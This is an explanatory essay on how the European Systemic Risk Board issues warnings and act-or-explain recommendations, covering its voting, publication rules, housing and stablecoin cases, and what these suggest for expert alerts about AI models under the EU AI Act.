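# European Systemic Risk Board warnings and act-or-explain recommendations as a model for expert alerts about AI models

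## What the European Systemic Risk Board does, and what an alert about an AI model is

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Other authorities oversee the health of individual banks and insurers. The EU created the ESRB in 2010, after the financial crisis. It is based in Frankfurt, and the European Central Bank (ECB) provides its secretariat. The ESRB can issue a warning, which gives notice of a significant risk, or a recommendation, which asks an authority to take a specified action by a deadline. Whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why not. The ESRB cannot fine banks or give orders to governments.

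EU law has had a similar mechanism for artificial intelligence since 2024. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a panel of independent experts can formally alert the European Commission, the EU's executive, to an AI model that may pose a serious risk. The panel has no power over the companies that build such models, and it cannot make the Commission act. The ESRB has worked with similarly limited powers since its first recommendation in 2011, and it has published how the authorities it addressed responded. That record can help anyone who has to design an expert alert about an AI model or judge whether one works.

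### Loans that fail together

Suppose a bank has made 1,000 home loans of equal size, and in an average year 2% of the borrowers stop paying. The loans are individually sound. If borrowers stop paying for unrelated reasons, such as divorce or illness, the bank can expect about 20 defaults a year and will practically never see more than 40.

Now suppose all the borrowers depend on the same thing, such as jobs and house prices in one region. In nine years out of ten only 1% of them default, and in the tenth year 11% do. The average is still 2%, so each loan looks as safe as before, but one year in ten brings 110 defaults. If the bank loses half of every defaulted loan, the bad year costs it 5.5% of its total lending, and a bank with a cushion of 4% becomes insolvent. Other banks that lent to similar borrowers have their bad year at the same time. They all sell repossessed houses into the same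 market, which pushes prices down further, and they cut their lending to firms that have nothing to do with housing.

That last step makes the risk systemic. The ESRB's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy, the part that makes and sells things other than finance.

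Something close to this example happened in the United States after 2005 and spread to Europe. In October 2008 the Commission's president asked Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to chair a group to propose reforms. De Larosière, Balcerowicz and colleagues described what had happened in their February 2009 report. American lending to borrowers with weak credit rose from 180 billion dollars in 2001 to 625 billion in 2005. Lenders who knew they would sell a loan had no reason to check whether the borrower could pay. Banks bundled the loans into securities, and rating agencies gave the safest slices their top grade, AAA, partly because they had underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a downturn.

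Supervisors mostly looked at one firm at a time. A supervisor who does this can find every bank sound and still miss that they are all exposed to the same risk. De Larosière and colleagues regarded this common exposure, far more than the failure of any single institution, as the main source of systemic risk. Regulation that aims at the stability of the whole system, rather than of single firms, is called macroprudential policy.

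### Why the EU built a board that cannot give orders

De Larosière and colleagues described failures of both detection and response. European supervisors did not spot how much exposure to complex securities some of their own banks had built up, often off the balance sheet. But the group also wrote that there had been "no shortage of comments about worrying developments", including the falling price of risk. In its view, early warning in Europe lacked a mechanism for turning such comments into action, and better detection alone would not have fixed that.

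So the group asked for "teeth" and proposed a European Systemic Risk Council whose warnings would require follow-up. If the council found a national supervisor's response inadequate, it would report the matter to the chairman of the Economic and Financial Committee, where finance ministries and central banks meet, with a view to further action against that supervisor.

The impact assessment for the European Commission's *European financial supervision* (2009) compared several places to put a systemic risk body. Members of the Economic and Financial Committee seek consensus, which weakens messages, and finance ministers would have a conflict of interest because warnings might be addressed to them. The ECB had the analysts, but missing a crisis could damage its standing as guardian of the currency, and some would object to giving one institution so much power. The planned network of financial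 supervisors focused on individual firms. The Commission favoured a new body that would draw on the ECB's expertise.

According to Agence Europe's *Council starts work on reforming financial supervision within EU* (2009), officials preparing for a meeting of finance ministers in early April 2009 were still considering whether the proposed board's advice should be binding. By September the Commission had decided against it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) withheld binding powers because the board's mission was broad and sensitive. The board was to be a "reputational" body, whose influence would come from independent judgement, good analysis and sharp conclusions.

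The reasoning is brief but easy to fill in. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations about any part of the financial system, from home loans to derivatives, and can direct them to member states as well as supervisors. If its powers were binding, a board of central bankers could tell an elected government how much its citizens may borrow to buy a house.

The legal basis also favoured an advisory board. The European Parliament and Council founded the ESRB on the treaty article for harmonising the internal market. In the preamble to the regulation, they relied on a 2006 judgment in which the Court of Justice had accepted that article as a basis for a European body where "non-binding supporting and framework measures" seemed appropriate. The passage they quoted supports an advisory board, but leaves open whether the same article could have supported one with binding powers.

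The duty to act or explain survived from the enforcement measures the group had wanted, as did reports to other EU institutions when an answer falls short. The European Commission thought this was enough to ensure that nobody could just ignore a recommendation. Others doubted it, and a committee of the British House of Commons had raised the prospect of a "toothless talking shop". Ferran and Alexander (2011) argued against this description in *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?*, using evidence from international finance, where most standards are "soft law", meaning rules that are not formally binding. Countries still write many of these standards into their own law, and the IMF and the World Bank use them to assess countries.

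That is a fair reply to the charge that soft bodies have no real influence. It is a weaker reply to the worry about hard cases because, as Ferran and Alexander conceded, persuasion has worked least well on powerful countries that do not expect to need outside money. They also noted that the ESRB, unlike other soft bodies, works alongside authorities with binding powers, and that its recommendations can lead those authorities to use them. This might give the ESRB more force, or it might make it slow and cautious for fear of the consequences of what it says. Ferran and Alexander wrote before the ESRB had issued any warnings or recommendations, so this was a forecast.

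### Who sits on the board, and whom it addresses

The ESRB's General Board, chaired by the President of the ECB, makes its decisions. Under the current regulation, the Board has 37 votes. Each of the 27 member states has one, normally held by the governor of its central bank, though a country may instead send someone from another authority that leads on financial stability. The other ten votes go to the ECB's president and vice-president, a representative of the Commission, the chairs of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. National supervisors attend without a vote. Board members may not hold posts in the financial industry or in a member state's central government.

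The European Parliament and Council justified the weight given to central banks by citing their expertise and their existing responsibility for financial stability. Ferran and Alexander questioned whether central banks were overrepresented in the membership, and whether people so embedded in an established system could think afresh about its faults. The independent academics and other outsiders on the ESRB's scientific committee have only three votes among them.

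Many of the people who vote on an ESRB alert come from the institutions that will have to deal with it, or from closely related ones. A governor may hesitate to criticise a colleague's country because his own may be next, but he may also take a message more seriously when he has helped to write it. The AI Act's panel is made up of outside experts and includes no regulators, so it can't count on either effect.

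Under the regulation, the possible addressees of a formal ESRB warning or recommendation include the EU itself, member states, national supervisors, the authorities that a country has designated for macroprudential measures, the EU supervisory authorities, and the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor. Recommendations may also go to the Commission when the problem lies in EU legislation. Banks and borrowers are not on the list, so even a persuasive alert can change the mortgage market only once another authority uses its own powers.

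### What an authority can do about a mortgage

Those powers come in two main kinds, and one loan can show the difference. A couple has saved 30,000 euros towards a 300,000-euro home and asks the bank for the other 270,000, which is 90% of the price.

A borrower-based measure limits the loan relative to the value of the home or to the borrower's income. With a loan-to-value limit of 90%, the couple can just afford the home. With a limit of 80%, the bank can lend them at most 240,000 euros for it, so they need another 30,000. If they have only their savings, the most expensive home they can buy costs 150,000 euros.

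Such a hard rule matters when prices fall. If the home loses 15% of its value, it is worth 255,000. Ignoring repayments and selling costs, a couple who borrowed 270,000 and then lost their jobs would still owe 15,000 after selling. If they had borrowed 240,000, they could repay the loan and have 15,000 left.

A capital-based measure requires the bank to fund more of its lending with its own capital, the money that its owners stand to lose before depositors do. In a simplified version (real requirements weight each loan by its risk), the authority might raise the required share from 4% to 6%. The bank would then need 16,200 euros of capital for the 270,000-euro loan, up from 10,800. The couple still get their loan and still end up 15,000 euros short after the fall in prices. If they cannot pay, the bank bears that loss, which 16,200 euros of capital would cover and 10,800 would not.

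The first kind of measure protects both the household and the bank, but it turns some buyers away. The second protects only the bank and leaves the household as deep in debt as before. It is also much less visible to voters, so a government that has received an alert about its housing market has a reason to prefer it.

### Alerts about AI models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market or the public, and can spread at scale. This partly matches the financial meaning, because if thousands of firms build on one model, they share its faults, much as the banks were exposed to the same housing market.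 But the Act's term also covers harms that don't depend on shared exposure, such as a model helping someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which faces stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The developer can contest the presumption. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same training text needs 1.08 × 10^25 and crosses it, though nobody supposes that danger begins between those two sizes.

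The number is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, with no argument about what the model will be able to do. But it measures the computation used in training, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from a large model's answers. A model can also solve harder problems by computing for longer on each answer, and the computation it does for users after release does not count towards the threshold. A model well below the threshold may therefore be dangerous, perhaps in only one field, and it may take a specialist in that field to notice.

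For that reason, the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. An alert from the expert panel, which the Act calls a qualified alert, is one way to start this process. Designation places extra duties on the model's provider, but an alert alone does not. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may study the alert and take no action, just as a finance ministry may with a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board. What, then, leads a recipient to act on a non-binding alert?

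## Choosing between a warning and a recommendation

A legal duty to reply can prompt a recipient to act, and the ESRB can create that duty only by issuing a recommendation. A finance ministry that receives a warning about its housing market does not have to reply.

The ESRB's founding regulation of 2010 distinguishes warnings from recommendations. It also provides a third instrument for an impending emergency, a confidential warning to the Council, where member states' ministers meet.

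| | Warning | Recommendation | Confidential emergency warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant systemic risk | A significant systemic risk that calls for a specified remedy | An emergency in the financial system may arise |
| Majority | More than half of the voting members present | Two-thirds of the votes cast | More than half of the voting members present |
| Possible addressees | The EU, member states, national and EU supervisors, national macroprudential authorities, the ECB as bank supervisor, authorities that wind up failing banks | The same, and the Commission on matters of EU legislation | The Council |
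| Deadline | None required | Required | None required |
| Duty on the addressee | None | Act or explain | None, though the Council is expected to consider whether to declare an emergency |

After an ESRB emergency warning, the Council can declare an emergency, which allows the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to issue binding orders to national supervisors.

### What a warning leaves to the ESRB

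In the preamble to the 2010 ESRB regulation, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the ESRB should monitor compliance with both warnings and recommendations, "based on reports from addressees". Article 17, which creates the duty to report, covers only recommendations. After a warning, the ESRB still has to monitor what happens, but it must gather the information itself.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can learn about some responses to a warning because countries notify it of their macroprudential measures. According to the *ESRB Annual Report 2025*, every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) notified it of at least one measure in the year to March 2026. The ESRB can therefore see, for example, that a country has introduced a new mortgage limit. But if a country has done nothing, the ESRB can't tell from the lack of a notification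 whether the authorities disagreed with the warning, lacked the legal power to act or forgot about it.

The ESRB can issue a warning before its members agree on a remedy. Suppose they agree that a country's home loans are getting dangerous, but some want a loan-to-value limit and others would rather make the banks hold more capital. With a warning, they can report the danger now and leave the choice of measure to the country, which may know its market better. To issue a recommendation, they would first have to agree on what to ask for and by when.

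Once the ESRB has found a significant risk, the regulation requires it to issue a warning and, "where appropriate", a recommendation. The ESRB can also start with a warning and follow with a recommendation if nothing changes. In a lending boom, however, each year it waits adds another year's worth of risky loans.

### Counting the votes

A warning is also easier to pass. At least two-thirds of the General Board's 37 voting members, or 25, must be present for a vote. If exactly 25 attend and none abstains, a warning needs 13 votes and a recommendation needs 17. If too few members attend, the chair can call an extraordinary meeting, which needs only one-third of them present.

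| Voting members present | Votes that carry a warning | Votes that carry a recommendation | Votes that block a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (extraordinary meeting) | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 25 (normal minimum) | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| 37 (all) | 19 | 25 | 13 |

Abstentions affect the two votes differently. The threshold for a warning is based on the members present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The threshold for a recommendation is based on the votes cast, and on the usual reading an abstention is not a vote cast. If seven of the 25 members abstain, 12 of the remaining 18 votes carry a recommendation, one fewer than a warning would need, even though the rules otherwise make a recommendation harder to adopt. Governors who dislike a recommendation but don't want to oppose it openly can therefore let it through by abstaining.

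Votes are unweighted, so Malta's counts as much as Germany's. The General Board may often not need to vote, since the Parliament and Council expected it to do so only where it could not reach consensus. Even so, anyone drafting a recommendation has to know who could block it and will probably write the text with them in mind.

### Governors and their own countries

When an alert concerns a single country, that country's governor has one of 37 votes and little power to block it. When a recommendation is addressed to all member states, 27 of the votes belong to people from countries that would have to respond, and 13 of them can block it if everyone is present. Even if the other ten members all vote in favour, they need 15 national votes to adopt a recommendation and nine to issue a warning.

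An alert to a group falls between these cases. Suppose nine countries have overheated housing markets, and all nine governors oppose an alert at a meeting of 25. They have enough votes to defeat a recommendation but are four short of defeating a warning. The higher majority required for a recommendation therefore protects addressees most when a problem is widespread, which is also when it is most likely to be systemic.

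Governors do not always defend their own country's inaction. A central bank that lacks the power to limit mortgages may want its government to grant that power, and its governor may be glad to have an ESRB recommendation to show the finance minister. The conflict of interest is stronger when the recommendation asks the central bank itself to do something it has so far avoided.

Article 7 of the regulation addresses this by requiring members to act impartially and solely in the interest of the EU as a whole. They may not seek or take instructions from a government, an EU institution or anyone else, and governments and others may not try to influence them. But the article does not require a governor to leave the room or abstain when the board votes on an alert to his own country or institution.

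Outsiders also have no way to check whether members follow the rule. Meetings are confidential, and any account the General Board publishes must not let readers identify individual members. This secrecy makes it easier for a governor to vote in his country's interest unnoticed, but also to vote against its wishes without having to answer for it at home.

### When a reply falls short

The addressee of a recommendation sends its reply to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. The General Board then grades compliance and may decide that the addressee has not followed the recommendation or has not adequately justified its inaction. The regulation reserves the two-thirds majority for adopting a recommendation and for making an alert public, so a simple majority is enough to find a reply inadequate. If 25 members vote, the ESRB needs 17 votes to adopt a recommendation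 but only 13 to find the reply inadequate.

Under Article 17(2), the ESRB informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the EU supervisory authorities concerned, under strict confidentiality rules. If the recommendation was public, Article 17(3) also allows the Parliament to invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision. The addressee may ask to take part in an exchange of views, but the article does not require it to appear.

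The procedure ends there, with no sanction. Because the regulation is binding law, the Commission could in principle take a member state to court for refusing to reply at all. If the Commission won, the state would have to reply to the ESRB but could still decline to act.

### Whether advice without sanctions can work

A government that thinks a mortgage limit would be unpopular loses little by explaining why it will not introduce one. Ferran and Alexander defended soft law but conceded that it works worst on powerful countries that do not need outside money. The IMF can refuse a loan, but the ESRB does not lend, so it has less leverage over governments.

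The European Parliament and Council hoped to create pressure by giving each alert an audience. Their preamble justifies sending alerts to the Council and the Commission as a way to increase the alerts' "influence and legitimacy". They also expected publicity to help compliance, though only "in certain circumstances". Both ideas depend on the audience caring about the alert. Ministers in the Council have a reason to avoid pressing a colleague, because their own countries may receive the next recommendation. Members of the European Parliament have less reason to hold back, but they have no power to set a country's mortgage limits.

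A better defence is that an addressee can reject the ESRB's advice, but a binding regulation requires it to reply. A ministry, for example, has to study the problem and explain its decision in writing by a set date. If house prices later collapse, the ESRB and three EU institutions will have that explanation on file.

The duty to act or explain probably helps most when an authority has neglected a problem or has not made up its mind. It helps much less when the authority has thought about the question and disagrees, because it already has its reasons and can write them down quickly.

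Binding powers would also have drawbacks. If the ESRB could order a country to limit mortgages, it would need a case that could survive a court challenge. By the time it could prove that a housing boom was dangerous, banks would already have made many of the loans. A board that only advises can speak earlier and on weaker evidence, and if it is wrong, the national authority can say so and carry on. Legal argument therefore cannot fully settle the disagreement over soft law, which depends partly on how often authorities fail to act because they weren't paying attention and how often because they had decided against it.

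### The stablecoin recommendation of 2025

Choosing whom to address can matter as much as choosing between a warning and a recommendation. In 2025 the ESRB had to make both choices about stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The issuer promises to buy the tokens back and holds reserves, such as bank deposits, to do so.

Since mid-2024 some issuers inside the EU have issued the same token jointly with partners outside it. Holders can treat the tokens as interchangeable, but each issuer follows its own country's rules and holds only part of the reserves. Suppose an EU company has issued $10 billion of tokens and its American partner $90 billion, each with matching reserves. Rumours spread, and people holding $15 billion want their money back. EU law gives holders strong rights to redeem at full value, so if the American company charges a fee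 or makes them wait, they turn to the EU company. After paying out $10 billion, it has no reserves left. The other $5 billion has to come from the United States, where the authorities may prefer to keep the reserves for American holders.

The European Systemic Risk Board's *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025) deals with this danger. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, has rules for tokens that several EU companies issue together, but it does not explicitly cover schemes with a partner outside the EU. National authorities disagreed about whether MiCA allowed such schemes. By September 2025, two companies had obtained authorisation to operate one.

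A licence from one country is valid throughout the EU, so if the ESRB had written only to the national authorities that license issuers, a single permissive authority could have undone the caution of all the others. The Commission was better placed to settle the question for the whole EU. Choosing the Commission also favoured a recommendation, because the regulation names it as a possible addressee of recommendations but not of warnings. The Commission also sits on the General Board, but its one vote could not have blocked the decision. According to Ledger Insights' *EU Systemic Risk Board recommends banning multi issuance stablecoins*, which cited Bloomberg, the ECB had proposed the measure and national regulators backed it.

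The General Board adopted the recommendation on 25 September 2025. In part A, it asked the Commission not to regard the schemes as permitted under current law and to report by 31 December that year. Parts B to J set out safeguards in case the Commission disagrees. The Commission would propose a procedure for judging whether another country's stablecoin rules are as strict as the EU's. The European Banking Authority (EBA) would make sure stress tests reflect the features of joint schemes, and supervisors would demand evidence that issuers' banks can move funds across borders quickly. Reports on these parts are due at the end of 2026 or 2027.

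This structure lets the Commission reject the ban and still take useful action. Its weakness is that several safeguards make sense only after someone has decided whether the schemes are legal. When Howcroft, reporting for Reuters, asked the EBA about the ESRB's concerns, a spokesperson agreed that mass redemptions were a risk but said the severity depended on the issuer's size and business model. The EBA was waiting for the Commission to clarify whether MiCA allowed joint issuance.

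The recommendation also gives no colour for the risk, although the European Parliament and Council had told the ESRB to develop a colour-coded scale and, where appropriate, to mark its alerts with it. The ESRB uses colours in its general risk assessment, where red stands for severe systemic risk, orange for elevated systemic risk and yellow for systemic risk. In March 2026 it classed two risks as severe, a disorderly market correction and financial stress among companies and households. It classed four others, including real estate, as elevated. None of these six numbered risks is specifically about stablecoins. A Commission official therefore had no grade in the recommendation to compare the stablecoin problem with the ESRB's other worries.

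In public, the Commission sounded unconvinced. Six crypto industry associations wrote to the responsible commissioner asking the EU to confirm that joint issuance was allowed in principle. Howcroft reported that a Commission spokesperson responded by calling MiCA a "robust and proportionate framework" for the risks of stablecoins. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU third country stablecoin multi issuance schemes under MiCAR* said the Commission's press statements of October 2025 suggested that it did not share the ESRB's major concerns, but that the legal position remained unclear.

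Article 17 requires a report, and a comment to the press does not count as one. The annual report of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) covers the period to 31 March 2026, three months after the deadline for part A. In its account of the recommendation, the ESRB says that it is monitoring implementation but does not mention a reply from the Commission.

The Commission did return to the subject in 2026, when it opened a review of MiCA. The consultation gave significant attention to joint issuance, among other topics, according to Ledger Insights' *EU Commission opens MiCA review, takes aim at multi-jurisdiction stablecoins*. A draft report by the European Parliament's economic committee also asked the Commission to propose a law to clarify the matter, according to Ledger Insights' *EU ECON committee report calls for multi-issuer stablecoin legislation*.

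It is unclear how much of this was due to the ESRB. MiCA already required the Commission to report by June 2027 on whether the EU needed a procedure for recognising other countries' rules, and the industry, which wanted the schemes allowed, was also pressing for clarity. The recommendation may have brought the question forward or made it more prominent. But the ESRB had asked for a quick decision that existing law did not permit the schemes, and a consultation on future law is much less than that.

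On 22 September 2026, almost a year after the recommendation, the ECB and the EU's 27 national central banks repeated in their response to the consultation that current rules do not allow joint issuance with companies outside the EU, according to CNA's *ECB, EU central banks suggest dropping stablecoin deposits rule*. Their response adds less independent support for the recommendation than the number of signatories suggests, because central banks hold most of the votes on the ESRB's General Board. The ESRB sent its own response a week later. In late October, Legal 500's *MiCAR 2.0* (2026) still described the reforms as proposals, with no revised law in force.

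## Publishing an alert or keeping it confidential

The ESRB published its stablecoin recommendation, so the industry could lobby against it and reporters could ask the Commission for its view. The board could have kept the recommendation confidential, because Article 18 of its founding regulation lets it decide case by case whether to publish a warning or recommendation. A government can ignore a confidential alert without its voters finding out, but a public one may frighten depositors and investors.

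### The steps to publication

Before the General Board votes on whether to publish, the ESRB must inform the Council early enough for the ministers to react. The article doesn't specify how many days' notice they get, and it gives them no veto. Publication needs a two-thirds majority, as adopting a recommendation does, and two-thirds of the voting members must be present, even at an extraordinary meeting. If the vote passes, the ESRB tells the addressees before it publishes, and they have the right to publish their own views and reasoning in response.

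The board can adopt a warning by simple majority but needs two-thirds of the votes to publish it. If 25 members vote and only 13 to 16 are in favour, the warning is issued confidentially. Nine governors from countries with overheated housing markets could therefore keep a warning secret even though they couldn't defeat it. Recommendations rarely have this problem, since they already need two-thirds of the votes to be adopted.

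Three senior members of the ESRB have criticized the Council's place in the procedure. In *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB*, Constâncio, Ingves and Sapir (2013) wrote that consulting the Council added about three weeks between adoption and publication. They asked the EU's legislators to review the step. The legislators have amended the regulation twice since then, in 2019 and 2025, but kept the step.

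### Who sees a confidential alert

When the ESRB sends an alert to its addressees, it also sends copies to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU supervisory authorities, under strict confidentiality rules. If the addressee is a national supervisor, the ESRB also informs that country's government. For a non-public alert, the General Board can require the recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement. The addressees and, where appropriate, the EU institutions must then take all necessary steps to keep the alert confidential.

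ESRB members and staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. Members from national authorities may share information with colleagues at home who need it for their legal duties, provided there are safeguards. Confidential information can still reach many people, since the General Board has 78 member institutions, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a group of its own senior members.

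Banks, borrowers and most elected politicians don't see a confidential warning. The ESRB's chair must meet the chair and vice-chairs of the European Parliament's economic committee behind closed doors at least twice a year, so a few members can ask questions, but they can't repeat the answers to voters. Secrecy also limits an addressee that agrees with the warning. For example, a supervisor that wants to impose an unpopular mortgage limit can't cite the warning to defend it.

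### From adoption to publication

Even an alert that the ESRB intends to publish starts as confidential. The ESRB's *Warnings* page lists the dates for each published warning.

| Warning | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, eight countries | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 |
| Housing, five countries | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 |
| Housing, five countries | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 |
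| EU financial system | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 |
| Cyber risks from advanced AI models | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 |

The housing warnings took much longer than the three weeks that Constâncio and colleagues blamed on the Council. A letter to the Dutch finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, explains most of the difference. It accompanied the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019) on Dutch housing, which the General Board adopted on the same day as that year's warnings. The letter is now public, although every page is marked "ECB-CONFIDENTIAL".

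The head of the ESRB's secretariat sent the recommendation on 10 July, 13 days after the vote. He told the minister that the ESRB would publish it and gave him 61 days, until 9 September, to submit any views he wanted made public. The ESRB published the recommendation 14 days after that deadline. The time allowed for a reply made up more than two-thirds of the 88 days between the vote and publication.

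According to the ESRB (2019), the General Board had already decided on 27 June to issue the alerts and make them public, so the minister was not being asked for permission. If the Board followed Article 18, it had informed the Council before that date. A reply could give the Dutch side of the argument but could no longer influence the vote.

The waiting period lets readers see the criticism and the answer together, and it gives a government time to act. In the next round, the ESRB sent recommendations to Austria and Germany. When it published them in February 2022, it reported that both countries had already announced new housing measures (ESRB, 2022). The prospect of publication may have led them to act sooner. But both had received earlier warnings, Austria in 2016 and Germany in 2019, and may have been preparing the measures anyway.

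The delay in publication hurts borrowers. A Dutch couple who took out a large mortgage in August 2019 could not have known that the ESRB had already asked their government to tighten the limit on such loans. A three-month delay may be tolerable for a danger that builds up over years, but it would be a long time to wait if the danger were growing week by week.

### Two warnings published within days

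The ESRB moved faster in September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, inflation was high and interest rates were rising. The General Board adopted a warning about the whole EU financial system on 22 September, and the ESRB's *The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2022) announced it a week later. The warning was addressed to the EU and to supervisors in general, so the ESRB did not have to wait for a single minister to reply.

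In its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022*, the ESRB identified three severe risks: financial strain on companies and households, a sharp fall in asset prices, and weaker banks as the economy slowed. It thought these could occur together and make each other worse. It asked authorities to use all their tools and asked banks to plan for severe scenarios.

The warning explains why the ESRB issued it but gives no separate reason for making it public. One reason may be that much of it is advice to banks, insurers and investment funds, which would never have seen a confidential version. Publication also carried less risk than the word "warning" implies, because the ESRB had already raised similar concerns in press releases in March and June.

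The timing was awkward because the Bank of England had to intervene in the British government bond market on 28 September, between the warning's adoption and its publication, to protect pension funds. Naked Capitalism's blog post *European Systemic Risk Board Issues First Ever "General Warning"* (2022) linked the two events and remarked that central banks are usually the last to admit that a crisis is coming. A reader who believes this would take a warning from a cautious institution as a sign that it knows something worse. EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* reported that the decision to issue the warning had prompted concern.

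The financial system held up. The ESRB's 2024 review acknowledged that some of the risks had not materialised and that the warning's effect was hard to quantify, but credited the warning with helping supervisors push through necessary reforms. That judgement comes from people who helped to run the ESRB, and the review does not compare what supervisors did with what they would have done without the warning.

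The ESRB's second quick publication, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), deals with advanced AI models that can find flaws in software and carry out cyberattacks on their own. The General Board had just raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from elevated to severe, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning is again addressed to a broad group, all EU institutions and member states, and it names no AI company.

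The ESRB published this warning on the same day that the European Central Bank released a letter giving the heads of large euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) reported that the Central Bank of Cyprus had drawn attention to the warning and expected the firms it supervises to strengthen their defences. A bank that read the warning could therefore also read what its supervisor wanted it to do. The warning itself mentions the ECB's request, so the letter was not a reaction to the publicity.

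### When publication helps and when it does harm

The ESRB argues that publication can encourage compliance. A minister can ignore a confidential letter, but once it is public, members of parliament can ask what he plans to do about it. Publicity also strengthens officials who already agree with the ESRB. After the 2016 housing warnings, the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Finland alerted to household debt* reported the warning to Finland and argued that the Finnish authorities needed better tools to limit new home loans. It added that the country's financial system faced no short-term threat.

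The law doesn't require a reply to an ESRB warning, but a public announcement can create an expectation of one. When the ESRB published its 2019 warnings, it said it expected the countries concerned to report back within a year.

The main argument for secrecy is that an alert may cause the crisis it warns about. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years and can't get the money back quickly. If enough depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell assets cheaply, and even a sound bank can fail. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still withdraw because she expects the alert to make others panic.

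Economists have studied this problem in bank stress tests, where a supervisor estimates how each bank would fare in a severe recession and then decides how much to publish. Suppose lenders can't tell ten banks apart, and will renew a bank's funding only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 80. Five have assets worth 110 and five have assets worth 70. The average is 90, so if the supervisor publishes nothing, all ten keep their funding. If it publishes every result, the five weak banks lose theirs.

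Suppose a recession lowers the value of every bank's assets by 20. The average falls to 70. If lenders know this and the supervisor publishes nothing, all ten banks lose their funding. If the supervisor publishes every result, the five banks whose assets are now worth 90 keep theirs.

The supervisor can do slightly better by announcing a list of six banks that includes one of the weak ones. Lenders know that one bank on the list is worth only 50, but not which one. The six banks are worth 83.3 on average, so lenders fund them all. With a second weak bank on the list, the average would drop to 78.6 and all seven would lose their funding.

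This simplifies the reasoning in Goldstein and Leitner's *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018). In their model, disclosure can prevent banks from sharing risks with one another, but when confidence is already too low, some disclosure is necessary to keep the market working.

Unlike stress tests, ESRB warnings do not rank individual banks, but a general warning can still lower what lenders expect of every bank. The banks in the example keep their funding if a warning reduces their expected value from 90 to 85, but they all lose it if an equally bad warning reduces that value from 82 to 77. Publication is therefore safest early, while banks still have a good margin, or when the warning tells investors little that is new.

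The housing warnings fit the first condition. In 2019 the ESRB described the dangers as medium-term and said it had found no significant direct near-term risks to the banks concerned from their home loans. It issued the 2022 warning in more unsettled markets, but it had prepared readers for it and described EU banks as well capitalised overall.

Goldstein and Sapra listed further drawbacks of disclosure in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014). Investors may overreact to a public signal, and banks may change their behaviour to pass the test. Investors may also do less research of their own, so supervisors would learn less from market prices. But investors who know which banks are weak can charge them more for funding, which gives the banks a reason to improve. Only part of this applies to a housing warning, because a government that leaves mortgages unregulated does not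 pay a higher interest rate as directly as a weak bank does. Most of the pressure therefore has to come from voters, parliament and the press.

Experience with stress tests suggests that publication works better when someone is ready to fix the problems it reveals. In May 2009 the US authorities published results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The government had promised to supply capital if private investors would not, and confidence in the banks recovered. In July 2010 European supervisors published much milder results, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. Ireland had to seek an international rescue that November. The two cases differed in many other ways, but the Irish one shows that publication can also give false reassurance.

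People may also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Suppose a crisis occurs in 10 years out of 100, and an expert body warns in nine of those 10 years and in 27 of the 90 calm years. Its warnings are informative, because the chance of a crisis is 25% in a year with a warning, compared with 10% overall. Yet the public sees no crisis after 27 of the 36 warnings. A warning that prompts governments to prevent a crisis also looks like a false alarm.

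Constâncio and colleagues advised the ESRB to use recommendations sparingly to avoid weakening their impact. The ESRB has been at least as sparing with public warnings, which it has issued on five occasions. Eighteen of the warnings went to individual countries about housing, and the other two were general.

The ESRB can avoid harming a single firm more easily than experts issuing an alert about one AI model could. Its secrecy rules forbid members to disclose confidential information in a form that identifies an individual financial institution, and a warning about a country's mortgages makes sense without naming a bank. An alert about one AI model concerns a specific product and its developer. In a field with few leading developers, readers might guess the name even if the experts left it out.

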